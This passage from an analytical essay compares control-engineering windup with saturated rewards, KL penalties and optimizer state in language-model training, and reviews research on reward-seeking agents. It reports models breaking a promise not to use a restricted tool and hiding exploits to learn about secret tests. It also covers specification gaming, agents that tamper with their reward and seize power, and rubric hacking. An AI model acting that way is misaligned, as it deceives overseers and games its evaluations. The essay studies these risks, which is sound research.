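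A ceiling has a different drawback, since the developer needs a rough idea of the correct multiplier in advance. In the chatbot model, the correct multiplier is 2.24, so a ceiling of 3 leaves enough room. With a ceiling of 2, the average cost would settle at 0.125, above the limit of 0.1.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, use a ceiling when training language models to give shorter answers. Their multiplier rises when the average length of a batch, L, exceeds a budget B, and falls when it is below the budget:

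λ′ = λ + η(L/B − 1), kept between 0 and Λ

They choose the ceiling Λ by asking when a length penalty would favor a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the penalty is λ times the fraction by which an answer exceeds the budget. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, a correct answer of 4,000 tokens scores 1 − λ, while a wrong answer within the budget scores 0. If λ is above 1, the short wrong answer wins. For a maximum answer length L_max, the ceiling

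Λ = B/(L_max − B)

keeps every correct answer from scoring below a wrong one that fits the budget.

Training a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with a 2,000-token budget reduced its average answer length across four tests from 5,176 to 2,462 tokens, while accuracy fell only from 51.1% to 50.3%. Liu and colleagues also tried a penalty that kept rewarding shorter answers below the budget. Early in training, the answers collapsed to extremely short, degenerate text. This resembles the over-cautious chatbot, but they attribute the collapse to the shape of the penalty, and a multiplier at its correct value could produce the same pressure.

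They fixed this by making the penalty zero for every answer within the budget, which deliberately creates a plateau. But they still used the unclipped average length to update the multiplier. If they had used the clipped penalty there too, the error could never have been negative, so the multiplier could never have fallen.

Measured length is also capped in this system, because training cuts answers off at about 4,000 tokens. An answer that would have run to 10,000 tokens counts as 4,000. The cap slows the multiplier's growth, but it also means that a drop from 10,000 tokens to 5,000 doesn't show up in the measurement. Some tests limited the multiplier to 0.3 and used a step size of 0.002. If the average length settled 10% below the budget, the multiplier would need 1,500 steps to fall from 0.3 to zero, five times the length of the 300-step runs. In practice, lengths stayed near the budget,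 where a positive multiplier may have been appropriate.

### Adjustable KL penalties

Under Ziegler and colleagues' rule, the KL coefficient β also accumulates changes over time. The rule adjusts β by at most 2% per step to hold the policy's divergence from the reference at a target. If the measured divergence stays below the target, β keeps shrinking toward zero, and the penalty may be negligible when the policy starts to drift.

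*SAFE* (Maity, 2026) describes a run that fits this pattern. The divergence estimate rose from −0.09 at step 1,400 to 0.12 at step 1,450 and 2.89 at step 1,550, while the reward fell from 0.71 to 0.41. Maity blames an adaptive controller that relaxed the constraint whenever the estimate was negative.

The KL estimate can be negative even though the true KL divergence can't. The estimate is the average of log π − log π_ref over sampled tokens, where π and π_ref are the probabilities under the policy and the reference, and a small sample can make that average negative. Maity attributes negative estimates to sampling effects and estimator bias. Sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain negative estimates that persist. In a related run, the estimate averaged −0.241 over 2,000 steps, which suggests a systematic error, such as a difference between the probabilities used to generate the tokens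 and those used in the formula.

Under the rule of Ziegler and colleagues, 500 steps of negative estimates would reduce β to about 0.004% of its starting value. β would then need about 510 steps to recover, growing at 2% per step. In the 100 steps between estimates of 0.12 and 2.89, it could grow only about sevenfold. This is real windup, caused by a biased measurement and a clipped error, and a minimum value for β would limit it. A collapse could happen this way, but the calculation can't confirm the cause because Maity doesn't report β.

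Maity's own method, SAFE, replaces the adjustable coefficient with an adjustable threshold. The policy pays no KL penalty while a smoothed divergence estimate is below a threshold τ, and above it the penalty grows with the square of the excess. A PID controller raises τ when the reward is improving quickly and lowers it when improvement slows. Its error is

e = change in the smoothed reward − 0.001

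Maity clamps the sum of these errors between −1 and 1, explicitly to prevent windup, and keeps τ between 0.1 and 0.6.

The setpoint makes windup almost certain in a long run. The changes in the smoothed reward add up to its total rise, so before clamping the sum is

sum of errors = total rise in smoothed reward − 0.001 · number of steps

The highest reward recorded in Maity's SAFE run was 0.748. If the smoothed reward starts at zero or above, it can rise by at most 0.748, and the sum must reach −1 by about step 1,750, or sooner if the reward starts high. To bring the sum back to zero, the smoothed reward would have to rise by more than 1, more than the whole range observed. The clamp stops the sum from falling further, but it is too wide to let the controller recover.

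τ can't fall below 0.1, which limits the damage. How close it gets to that floor depends on the integral gain and a multiplier that varies with the training phase. A target improvement of zero would suit a bounded reward better, since a reward near its maximum can't keep rising by 0.001 every step.

Maity tested SAFE by training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model, for 2,000 steps against one reward model. The table compares SAFE with PPO and with an intermediate version that used two critics and a one-sided KL penalty but no PID controller.

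| Measure | PPO | Intermediate version | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward over the run | 0.689 | 0.672 | 0.725 |
| Average reward in the last 50 steps | 0.726 | 0.714 | 0.729 |
| Standard deviation of reward | 0.079 | 0.054 | 0.029 |
| Reward drops of more than 20% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Spikes in the critic's loss | 28 | 1,256 | 435 |

SAFE's reward was 5% higher than PPO's on average but less than 0.5% higher at the end, so its main benefit was steadier training. Its critic, however, was less stable than PPO's. SAFE also changed how the penalty depends on entropy and divided training into phases, and Maity acknowledges that the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these changes from those of the PID controller.

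Maity's significance tests treat the steps of a run as independent samples, although neighboring steps come from nearly the same policy, so the tiny p-values overstate the evidence. The paper also gives SAFE's mean KL estimate as 0.173 in one table and −0.053 in another. The results therefore give little reason to credit the anti-windup clamp with any of the improvement.

### Weights that grow after the errors are gone

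A network's weights can keep growing when its training loss is almost zero. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2018) explained this for linear classifiers in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. Their result concerns data that the classifier can separate without error, and losses such as the logistic loss

loss = log(1 + e^(−m))

where the margin m is positive when the classifier is right and grows with its confidence. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so larger weights always reduce it slightly. Soudry and colleagues proved that the size of the weights grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, while their direction slowly approaches the one that separates the two classes by the widest margin.

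With a single weight w, one example whose margin equals w, and a step size of 1, the update is approximately

dw/dt = 1/(1 + e^w)

The error shrinks as the weight grows, so the weight reaches only about 6.9 after 1,000 steps and 13.8 after a million. With a stuck cost, the error would stay constant and the multiplier would grow a thousandfold between step 1,000 and step one million.

A confident classifier that is suddenly wrong also recovers faster than a wound-up controller, because its error is very large. If the correct label changes when w is 13.8, the error immediately becomes almost 1, and the weight returns to zero in about 15 steps. The controller responds slowly because its new error is small compared with what it has stored.

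A policy trained on rewards doesn't have this advantage. Consider a choice between outputs A and B, where z is the logarithm of their odds and A scores one point more than B. The average policy gradient is

dz/dt = σ(z) · (1 − σ(z))

Starting from even odds, the policy takes about 1,000 time units to reach a 99.9% chance of choosing A. If B then becomes the better output by one point, the gradient reverses but stays just as small, so the policy takes another 1,000 units to return to even odds. Because it rarely samples B, it gets little feedback showing that B is now better. This delay resembles windup, but it comes from too few informative samples rather than a large stored error. A fixed rule that sometimes samples B could shorten the delay without changing what the weights store.

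Very large outputs can also cause numerical failure. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, studied networks that fit their training data long before they perform well on new data, a delay known as grokking. After the networks fit the data, the gradients mostly increased the scale of the outputs without changing the predictions. The outputs eventually became so large that rounding gave an example's correct answer a probability of exactly 1. The example's loss and gradient were then exactly zero, and learning could stop before the network performed well on new data.

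The rounding happens in softmax, the function that turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities. It divides the exponential of each output by the sum of all the exponentials. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 gives exactly 1. With two possible answers, a gap of about 17 between their raw outputs makes the smaller exponential too small to change the sum.

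Prieto and colleagues showed that preventing this failure allowed grokking without the usual regularization. One remedy replaced softmax's exponential with a function that grows more slowly. Another removed the part of each gradient that points along the current weights, so that training could no longer reduce the loss just by scaling them up. The second remedy looks like an anti-windup correction because it blocks growth that no longer improves the predictions. But windup begins when a limit makes the controller's action ineffective, whereas here the growth of the weights creates the limit, which then stops the growth.

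### Momentum and Adam

Momentum is a leaky accumulator. If each step keeps 90% of the stored momentum, only about 1% remains 44 steps after the gradient disappears. Momentum can therefore cause overshoot, but it can't build up the unlimited excess that makes windup last so long.

The Adam optimizer stores two leaky averages for each parameter, one of its gradient g and one of the gradient's square. With the common settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, they are

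m′ = 0.9m + 0.1g

v′ = 0.999v + 0.001g²

Adam moves the parameter by the learning rate times m/√v, apart from a small constant and a correction early in training. If the gradient is always 1, the averages m and v both settle at 1, and each step equals the learning rate.

If every group of answers is tied for 5,000 steps and no other term contributes a gradient, the first average, m, quickly shrinks to almost zero. The second, v, falls to 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.0067, and its square root to about 0.082. When gradients of 1 return, m recovers within a few dozen steps, but v takes thousands.

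| Steps after the gradient returns | m | √v | Step size relative to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.088 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.108 | 3.8 |
| 17 | 0.83 | 0.153 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.318 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.797 | 1.3 |

Over the first 100 steps after the signal returns, the parameter moves about four times as far as it normally would, because the stored value has become too small. This is the reverse of windup, but both make the system respond too strongly when the signal returns. Clipping large gradients wouldn't help, because the returning gradients are of ordinary size.

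However long the silence lasts, the steps would peak at no more than about 6.6 times their normal size. With β₂ = 0.95, a common setting in language-model pretraining, the peak would be only about 10% above normal. Real silences are also rarely complete, because a few groups usually still contain different scores and a KL penalty may add its own gradient.

A developer could prevent the problem by skipping Adam's update when a batch contains no signal. Both averages would then keep their old values until gradients return, just as conditional integration freezes an integral during saturation. This works only if the software checks for a missing signal before calling the optimizer, because Adam averages in a zero gradient like any other.

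## Agents that themselves aim at a bounded reward

When all the scores in a batch are tied, they give the optimizer no basis for changing the policy. A trained agent that pursues its own score may still have a reason to act, because it can compare expected future scores, which can differ even when every past score was perfect.

Training an agent with reward doesn't necessarily make it aim at reward. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot earns reward for putting trash in a bin, training reinforces its routines for spotting and carrying trash. Training reinforces thoughts about reward only if the robot already has them and they contribute to its success.

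Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without a completed task to a completed task without reward. Selecting for high reward doesn't guarantee this preference. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects equally for reaching goals, reaching red objects and obtaining reward. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success but didn't produce animals that pursue it for its own sake.

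The essay covers algorithms such as PPO, but Turner acknowledges not having analyzed what changes when reward training starts from a pretrained language model. This gap is important because language models have already read about rewards and graders before that training begins, so the training can reinforce reasoning about them from the start.

### Evidence that some models pursue scores

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built tasks on which models can score highly by taking unintended actions. Every model they tested took such actions at a non-negligible rate in most of the eight settings, five of which didn't involve coding. But this doesn't show that the models were pursuing scores. A model may skip difficult software tests out of habit, without reasoning about how it is graded, as Højmark, Scheurer and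 colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*.

Their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), tests for score-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who value honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The grader and the leaders must disagree because a model that learns only what the grader likes may assume that users and developers like it too.

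In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. A late checkpoint from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model broke the promise 87% of the time when documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

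The grader's influence on trivial choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code, also tended to grow over the run. For these choices, Højmark and colleagues measured the difference between the copies in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), because percentages near 0 or 100 have little room to move, so the measurement itself could saturate.

They checked the method on three models they had trained to please users, graders or OpenAI's leaders. On short Python tasks, it identified the right target each time. They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. That version shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

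These results are good evidence that beliefs about grading can control a model's behavior, at least in the settings tested. They don't show whether the model values a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further training. They also don't show that it plans to secure reward far into the future. In one transcript published by OpenAI, a model reasons about how to "maximize final reward" but adds that "we only care about grade for this conversation". If that describes its aim accurately, the model has little reason to protect rewards after the conversation ends.

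### Why reaching the maximum may not be enough

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 if its task is complete and 0 otherwise, and always chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Its expected reward is the probability that the task is complete, and the agent can't be certain that it is, since its sensors or memory could be wrong. If a further action would raise that probability and carries no penalty, the agent prefers it to stopping.

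In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) describes an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. After making them, the AI may have miscounted, so it counts them again, inspects each one, and builds more equipment to reduce the remaining doubt. It could spend unlimited resources on this checking even though its goal is finite.

If the agent is 99.9% confident and another check would add 0.01 percentage points, the check raises its expected reward from 0.999 to 0.9991. A free check is therefore worth making, because even a tiny increase in probability makes checking the better option.

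A small cost can reverse the decision. If V is the value at stake, Δp the increase in the probability of success, and k the cost of the check, the agent makes the check only if

Δp · V > k

With V = 1 and Δp = 0.0001, the agent stops if the penalty for another check is 0.0002. How many checks it makes before stopping depends on the stakes and on how quickly the checks lose their value. The table uses an initial failure risk of 0.001 and a penalty of 0.0001 per check.

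| Value at stake | If each check removes 90% of the remaining risk | If the risk after n checks is 0.001/(n + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 check | 2 checks |
| 1,000,000 | 7 checks | about 3,160 checks |

The stakes can be this high even if no single reward exceeds 1, because an agent may expect a reward at every step for a million steps. Michael Cohen, a researcher on advanced AI agents, gives a similar example in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. An agent could raise its probability of receiving the maximum reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. The gain is worth about 0.9 years of full reward, so the agent would give up a day's reward to get it. Maximizing the average reward instead of the sum doesn't change this, because averaging shrinks the gain and the loss by the same factor.

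A penalty also fails if it covers only some of the activity the agent causes. If a developer penalizes the agent for each of its own actions, one action with a small penalty could start a separate program that keeps checking indefinitely. Cohen adds that people intuitively see using energy as bad, but it is unclear how to build that attitude into an agent.

### Agents that intervene in their own reward

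*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that has to learn what its reward depends on. In the main example, a magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as a reward.

All of the agent's experience is equally consistent with the reward being the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The agent can find out which is true by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the paper, so the agent learns that it should control what the camera sees, whatever happens to the world.

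The argument that this would be catastrophic has six assumptions, which Cohen sets out in the interview:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and recognizes the value of information.
3. It doesn't start with a strong bias toward the explanation its designers intended.
4. Experiments to tell the explanations apart are cheap.
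5. Some available course of action would give it enough power to secure its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat less capable opponents, including people, if winning is possible.

If all six hold, the agent seizes control of its reward and then protects that control. More energy can always reduce the risk that an asteroid or a person will damage the camera. According to The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, the agent would therefore compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth. The limit of 1 on its reward doesn't prevent this, because the agent maximizes the probability of receiving a 1 forever.

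The assumption about bias fails for some agents. Cohen accepts that a chess program would probably adopt the simple explanation that winning brings reward. To consider the alternative explanation, the program would have to model a computer on Earth that evaluates its games, and it would have almost no way to test this by moving pieces. An agent that already needs a detailed model of cameras, computers and people could consider that explanation much more easily.

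Developers might try to teach the agent that some camera readings don't count, perhaps by pressing a button whenever something blocks the view. The agent could then conclude that reward equals the number the camera records except when someone presses the button. This explanation is more complex, but it still fits the evidence and gives the agent a reason to interfere. Cohen leaves open whether developers could make such explanations so complex that the agent would ignore them.

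Turner challenges a more basic premise, arguing that a trained policy may not aim at reward at all. Cohen replies that an agent facing unfamiliar tasks needs to learn from some of its observations what counts as success. A player of a new video game has to watch the score, for example, and an agent could interfere with whatever plays that role. This reply works well for agents that keep learning their goals from feedback, but it is weaker for a language model that takes its task from written instructions and receives no rewards after training. Højmark and colleagues note that when no grader is present, a score-seeking model's target is undefined, so its behavior is hard to predict.

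The agent must also care about the distant future. Suppose an experiment loses the agent one unit of reward now but gains it an extra 0.01 at every later step. If the agent values each step at 90% of the one before, the total gain is worth only 0.1, so it doesn't experiment. At 99.9%, the gain is worth 10, so it does experiment. Cohen agrees that a sufficiently short-sighted agent wouldn't behave as the argument predicts, and that developers might only ever use such agents, but still considers the bad outcome likely in practice.

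Evidence from current systems bears on the argument only indirectly. Cohen expects that a long-term planner too weak to take control would avoid visible misbehavior, because people would shut it down. Some current models misbehave visibly. Højmark and colleagues cite tests by the evaluation group METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its submissions to learn about secret tests. This looks more like pursuing the immediate score, or acting from habit, than patient planning. But an absence of such incidents wouldn't be reassuring either, because on Cohen's account a weak long-term planner would also avoid them.

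### Making the agent sure of its reward

One response is to remove the agent's ability to improve its score. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes training models so that any reward hacking comes from a simple desire to score well on the current task. In deployment, the developer would truthfully promise the model the maximum score for any behavior that isn't dangerous. Every such action would then have the same expected score, so the model's other motivations would determine what it does.

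This depends heavily on a model's trust in the promise. Suppose the model assigns a 0.1% chance to the promise being false, and that if it is false, cheating would earn the score while an honest attempt would fail. Cheating then adds 0.001 to the model's expected score, so the model will cheat unless something else it values outweighs that gain. Redwood Research therefore wants the model to believe developers' statements about scoring, which would require developers to keep those statements reliable.

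The proposal also depends on good motivations surviving training, so that they can guide the model once the desire for a score has no effect. Reward training might displace them. It might also teach particular cheats as reflexes, which a promise wouldn't stop, or tie the model's skills to score-seeking so closely that it tries less hard when its score is guaranteed. Redwood Research hasn't yet reported results from its experiments on the idea.

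### Satisficers

A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected score reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, an agent that is 99.9% sure of success needs no further checks. An agent that maximizes a capped score would still prefer an expected score of 0.9991 to one of 0.999.

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong (2011) argues that a satisficer's threshold doesn't determine which acceptable plan it chooses. If the satisficer can rewrite itself, one plan is to become a maximizer of the same score. A maximizer would normally do at least as well as the satisficer, so if the threshold is attainable, this plan should reach it. It may also be easier to find than a detailed plan for the task.

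The argument shows that a satisficer may accept becoming a maximizer, but not that it prefers to. If doing nothing already meets the threshold, the agent has no particular reason to change. In other cases, its behavior, and therefore its safety, depends on unstated parts of its decision rule, such as the order in which it considers plans or how it breaks ties. A rule to choose the acceptable plan that takes the least effort might not help, because rewriting a few lines of its own code could take very little effort.

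### Quantilizers

In *Quantilizers*, Taylor (2016) has the designer specify a base distribution γ, which gives a probability to each possible action and might describe what a careful person would do. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the base probability, and chooses at random among them in proportion to their base probabilities.

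This rule makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. So for any cost c that is never negative,

average c under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · average c under γ

The designer doesn't need to know what the harm is. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Suppose one in a million plans under γ is highly profitable but crashes the market. A maximizer always chooses that plan if it scores highest, while a quantilizer with q = 1% chooses it at most once in 10,000 times. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 under γ, the quantilizer still averages 0.995. Taylor also proves that no other rule with the same guarantee for every such harm can achieve a higher expected score.

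The rule also partly answers Armstrong. If a satisficer draws plans from γ until one meets its threshold, and 20% of plans do, it is a quantilizer with q = 20%. A plan to become a maximizer is then at most five times as likely as it was under γ. The same calculation gives the earlier limit for capped rewards in training.

The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. If an ordinary person would cause a disaster once in a million attempts and the task needs a plan from the best millionth, the bound permits a disaster every time. Repeated decisions also weaken the guarantee. An agent that quantilizes ten successive actions separately with q = 10% can make a particular sequence up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Choosing a whole plan at once avoids this multiplication, but the designer then needs a trustworthy distribution over whole plans.

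### Language models with a target level

The bounded-goal argument describes an agent that reaches its target and then takes excessive care to keep it. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) found that language models can fail more simply, by going far past the target. They tested GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two small models from 2024, in text simulations, with ten trials of 100 steps each. After every action, the models saw the new state and their rewards.

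| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Harvest a crop that regrows, without large swings | GPT-4o mini often harvested too little; Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much |
| Keep one quantity near a target despite random changes | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Keep two independent quantities near their targets | Both models sometimes pushed one far above its target |
| Divide ten units per step between two totals, with diminishing returns for each | Both models often put everything into one total |

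In one trial with two targets of 100, GPT-4o mini did well for the first few steps, then began consuming too much of the second resource. From step 31, it repeatedly raised its consumption by 5 units, with a few interruptions. By step 99 it was consuming 325 units, and the trial ended with the quantity 10,978 above its target. In another trial, the runaway increase began around step 42, and the quantity ended 227 above its target.

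The models could add to a quantity but couldn't reduce it, so after an overshoot they had to wait for random changes to bring it down. One early mistake could therefore cause a large final error. In these trials, however, the models kept adding more.

In the task with diminishing returns, one trial with Claude 3.5 Haiku ended with totals of 1,076 and 154. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that telling models in the instructions that balance was beneficial improved performance notably, but some failures remained. In one trial with this hint, GPT-4o mini ended with totals of 125 and 1,105. The researchers also report that models usually didn't recover once such behavior began.

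How often this happened is unclear. Pihlakas and Kuriakose published their raw data but chose not to report overall failure rates, and their examples are selected trials. Some trials succeeded from beginning to end.

The cause is also uncertain. One of their hypotheses is that models fall back on maximizing a single quantity without limit. Another is that they continue patterns in their own earlier answers, which would fit a run of 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 at least as well. Rewards peaked at the target level, so the runaway behavior lowered them. It is therefore poor evidence that the models were maximizing reward, and it doesn't test the argument about an agent that can never be certain of success. Both models are far less capable than the leading models of 2026, and the experiments don't show whether newer models would fail the same way.

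## Restoring a signal that still tells outputs apart

When a grader gives most answers the same mark, a developer can stop training on those answers or change the grading so that the marks differ again. Most published remedies have a counterpart in control engineering, but none of the comparisons is exact.

### Skipping tied groups

Conditional integration freezes a controller's integral during saturation. Its closest equivalent in reward training is dynamic sampling, from *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe for training language models on mathematics. The policy generates 16 answers to each problem, and the software discards any problem whose answers are all right or all wrong. It draws new problems until the batch contains 512 problems with mixed results.

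The two methods solve different problems. Freezing an integral stops it from growing, but a tied group already adds nothing to a GRPO update. Ties instead reduce the number of groups that contribute. If 80% of 512 groups are tied, only about 102 affect the update, and the ratio of signal to sampling noise is about 2.2 times lower than with a full batch. Dynamic sampling replaces the tied groups with untied ones.

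In tests on Qwen2.5-32B, dynamic sampling raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any of the recipe's five changes. The researchers added each change on top of the earlier ones, so the size of each gain may depend on the order.

DAPO's filter depends only on correctness, but its reward also penalizes very long answers. Without the filter, a group of correct answers could still produce an update based entirely on length. DAPO has no KL penalty, but in a system with one, discarding a tied group would also remove the penalty on that problem, leaving less to keep the policy's answers close to the reference model's.

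Dynamic sampling has to generate more answers per group it keeps as the policy improves. If the policy solves a problem 99% of the time and its answers are independent, about 85% of 16-answer groups are entirely correct and get discarded, so it takes nearly seven groups on average to keep one. The DAPO team still reached the same accuracy faster with dynamic sampling than without it.

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that dynamic sampling discards the signal from very hard and very easy problems instead of recovering it, which concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty. It proposes generating more answers to the harder problems. If a policy solves a problem 2% of the time, a group of 16 answers contains no correct one in 72% of cases, but a group of 64 contains none in 27%. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps dynamic sampling and gives extra weight to rare correct answers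 on hard problems. Neither approach helps when a grader gives full marks to a flawed answer, because more samples with the same flaw would also get full marks.

### Stopping the whole run

A developer can also stop training, but the training score is a poor guide to when. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) use a stopping signal from the policy instead. They sample ten answers to each of 300 questions with the rubric in the prompt, then measure how much less probable the policy makes those answers when the rubric is removed. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing it.

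In four runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the point where a panel of three stronger models rated the policy highest. The training score peaked at or near the end of every run. In the medical run with the weaker training grader, performance on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The measure can show when the policy has stopped learning the rubric, but not whether the rubric is right.

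Byrnes (2025), in *The perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, considers what can go wrong when optimization stops at the wrong time. In the hypothetical artificial general intelligence (AGI) he describes, one algorithm learns about the world while another adjusts the system's motivations toward its reward function. If the adjustment runs too long, the motivations fit the reward function too well, including its mistakes. A system rewarded for positive human feedback might kidnap people's families to force them to give positive feedback.

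Stopping too early causes other problems, because the system's motivations then depend on what it happened to learn first and on concepts that keep changing as it learns about the world. For example, a system that values "human flourishing" might encounter a new technology that fits some associations of that phrase but violates others, and its developers couldn't predict how it would apply the concept.

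There may be no good time to stop training early. Early stopping works if training finds the intended motivation before the flawed one. Byrnes thinks a system would probably learn to avoid being caught misleading people before it learned to avoid misleading them, because people get annoyed as a direct result of catching it. The motivation would then be wrong from the first update.

Byrnes sees more promise in freezing only some updates. In Byrnes's account of human compassion, the brain updates its model of other people only when they are present but still uses the model when they are absent, so people don't unlearn concern for a friend who isn't there to object. This is closer to conditional integration than early stopping is, because the freeze depends on whether a trustworthy measurement is available. The comparison fails because a frozen motivation, unlike a frozen integral, can change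 its effect as the concepts under it shift. Byrnes offers no complete solution, and the argument concerns a kind of system that nobody has built.

### Extending the grader's range

A developer can restore a saturated feedback signal by adding rubric criteria that separate the best answers. This is similar to replacing a sensor that has reached its limit with one that has a longer range.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, give a theoretical reason to concentrate on those answers. Let r be an answer's true quality, spread evenly from 0 to 1 under the reference model, and let f(r) be its score. Assume that the scores are also spread evenly from 0 to 1. The grader may then put answers in the wrong order, but it uses every part of its scale equally. If β is the price of the KL penalty, the average true quality under the best policy is

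∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) · e^(u/β) du / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)]

where f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of an answer with score u. The factor e^(u/β) makes high scores count much more than low ones. With β = 0.1, the top tenth of the scale carries 63% of the weight and the bottom half carries 0.7%. The KL divergence depends only on β, so grading errors lower quality without changing how far the policy moves.

With β = 0.02, a perfect grader gives an average quality of 0.98. Reversing the order of the best 10% of answers lowers that average to about 0.92, while reversing the worst 10% has no visible effect. Zhang and colleagues also find that a grader that ranks only the best 10% correctly comes close to the optimum once the policy has moved a moderate distance.

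The theorem doesn't cover saturation, because a grader that gives many answers its top mark doesn't spread its scores evenly, and f has no inverse where answers tie. The earlier example of a score capped at 0.9 does cover it. With the best tenth of answers tied, average quality approached 0.95 as β fell toward zero. Ranking those answers correctly would bring it to 1, and reversing their order would bring it to 0.90, so the tie lost half as much average quality as a complete reversal would. The theorem also assumes that answers of equal quality get the same score, so it can't represent an exploit that scores higher than other equally bad answers.

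To improve a rubric, Zhang and colleagues give GPT-4.1 the two highest-scoring answers from a pool and ask it to write criteria that distinguish them. They can then repeat this with the new top two. In one example, two answers that correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes both scored 18 out of 20. The revised rubric added credit for mentioning urgent imaging and other nerves that might be affected, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27. Neither answer had reached the original maximum, because both lacked a medical disclaimer, so a rubric can fail to separate good answers even when they score below its maximum.

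They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on 5,000 medical questions, using GPT-4.1-mini to check each criterion. In the table, the win rate is against Qwen3-8B, the finished version of the same model. "Good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the varied set from 16 leading models. The last two columns show how often the rubric and GPT-4.1 preferred the same answer in a separate test, counting ties as disagreements.

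| Rubric | Medical win rate | HealthBench score | Agreement on strong answers | Agreement on weak answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined with one good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Refined with one great pair | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Refined with four great, varied pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% | 69.8% |

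Training on the initial rubrics did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on great answers, which gave a win rate of 25.8%, so the rubrics had to be refined to be worth using. In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics refined with a single pair, peaked early and then declined rapidly. Policies trained on rubrics refined with four varied pairs declined much later.

Even the best rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on fewer than half of the strong pairs. Guessing without ties would give 50%, so ties probably account for much of the shortfall. The figures don't show whether refinement mainly removed ties or corrected wrong rankings. Zhang and colleagues deliberately used GPT-4.1 to write the rubrics and judge the policies as well, to avoid disagreements between the rubric writer and the judge, but this may inflate the win rates. The HealthBench scores, which use rubrics based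 on expert knowledge, are better evidence of real improvement.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks more directly for blind spots in a rubric. One language model writes an answer that gets full marks but contains a serious flaw, and another checks that the flaw is real. A third then revises the rubric so that the flawed answer loses marks. For instance, an answer that named Paris but placed it in Asia got full marks under a rubric that asked only for the capital of France.

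On nine sets of answer pairs with known preferences, the repaired rubrics identified the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the method in *Chasing the Tail* and 70.1% for unrefined rubrics. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so better criteria mattered more than a longer scale. Unlike extending a scale, revising a rubric changes what the grader measures. A mistake by the model that confirms the flaws can become part of the rubric.

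### Comparing answers with one another

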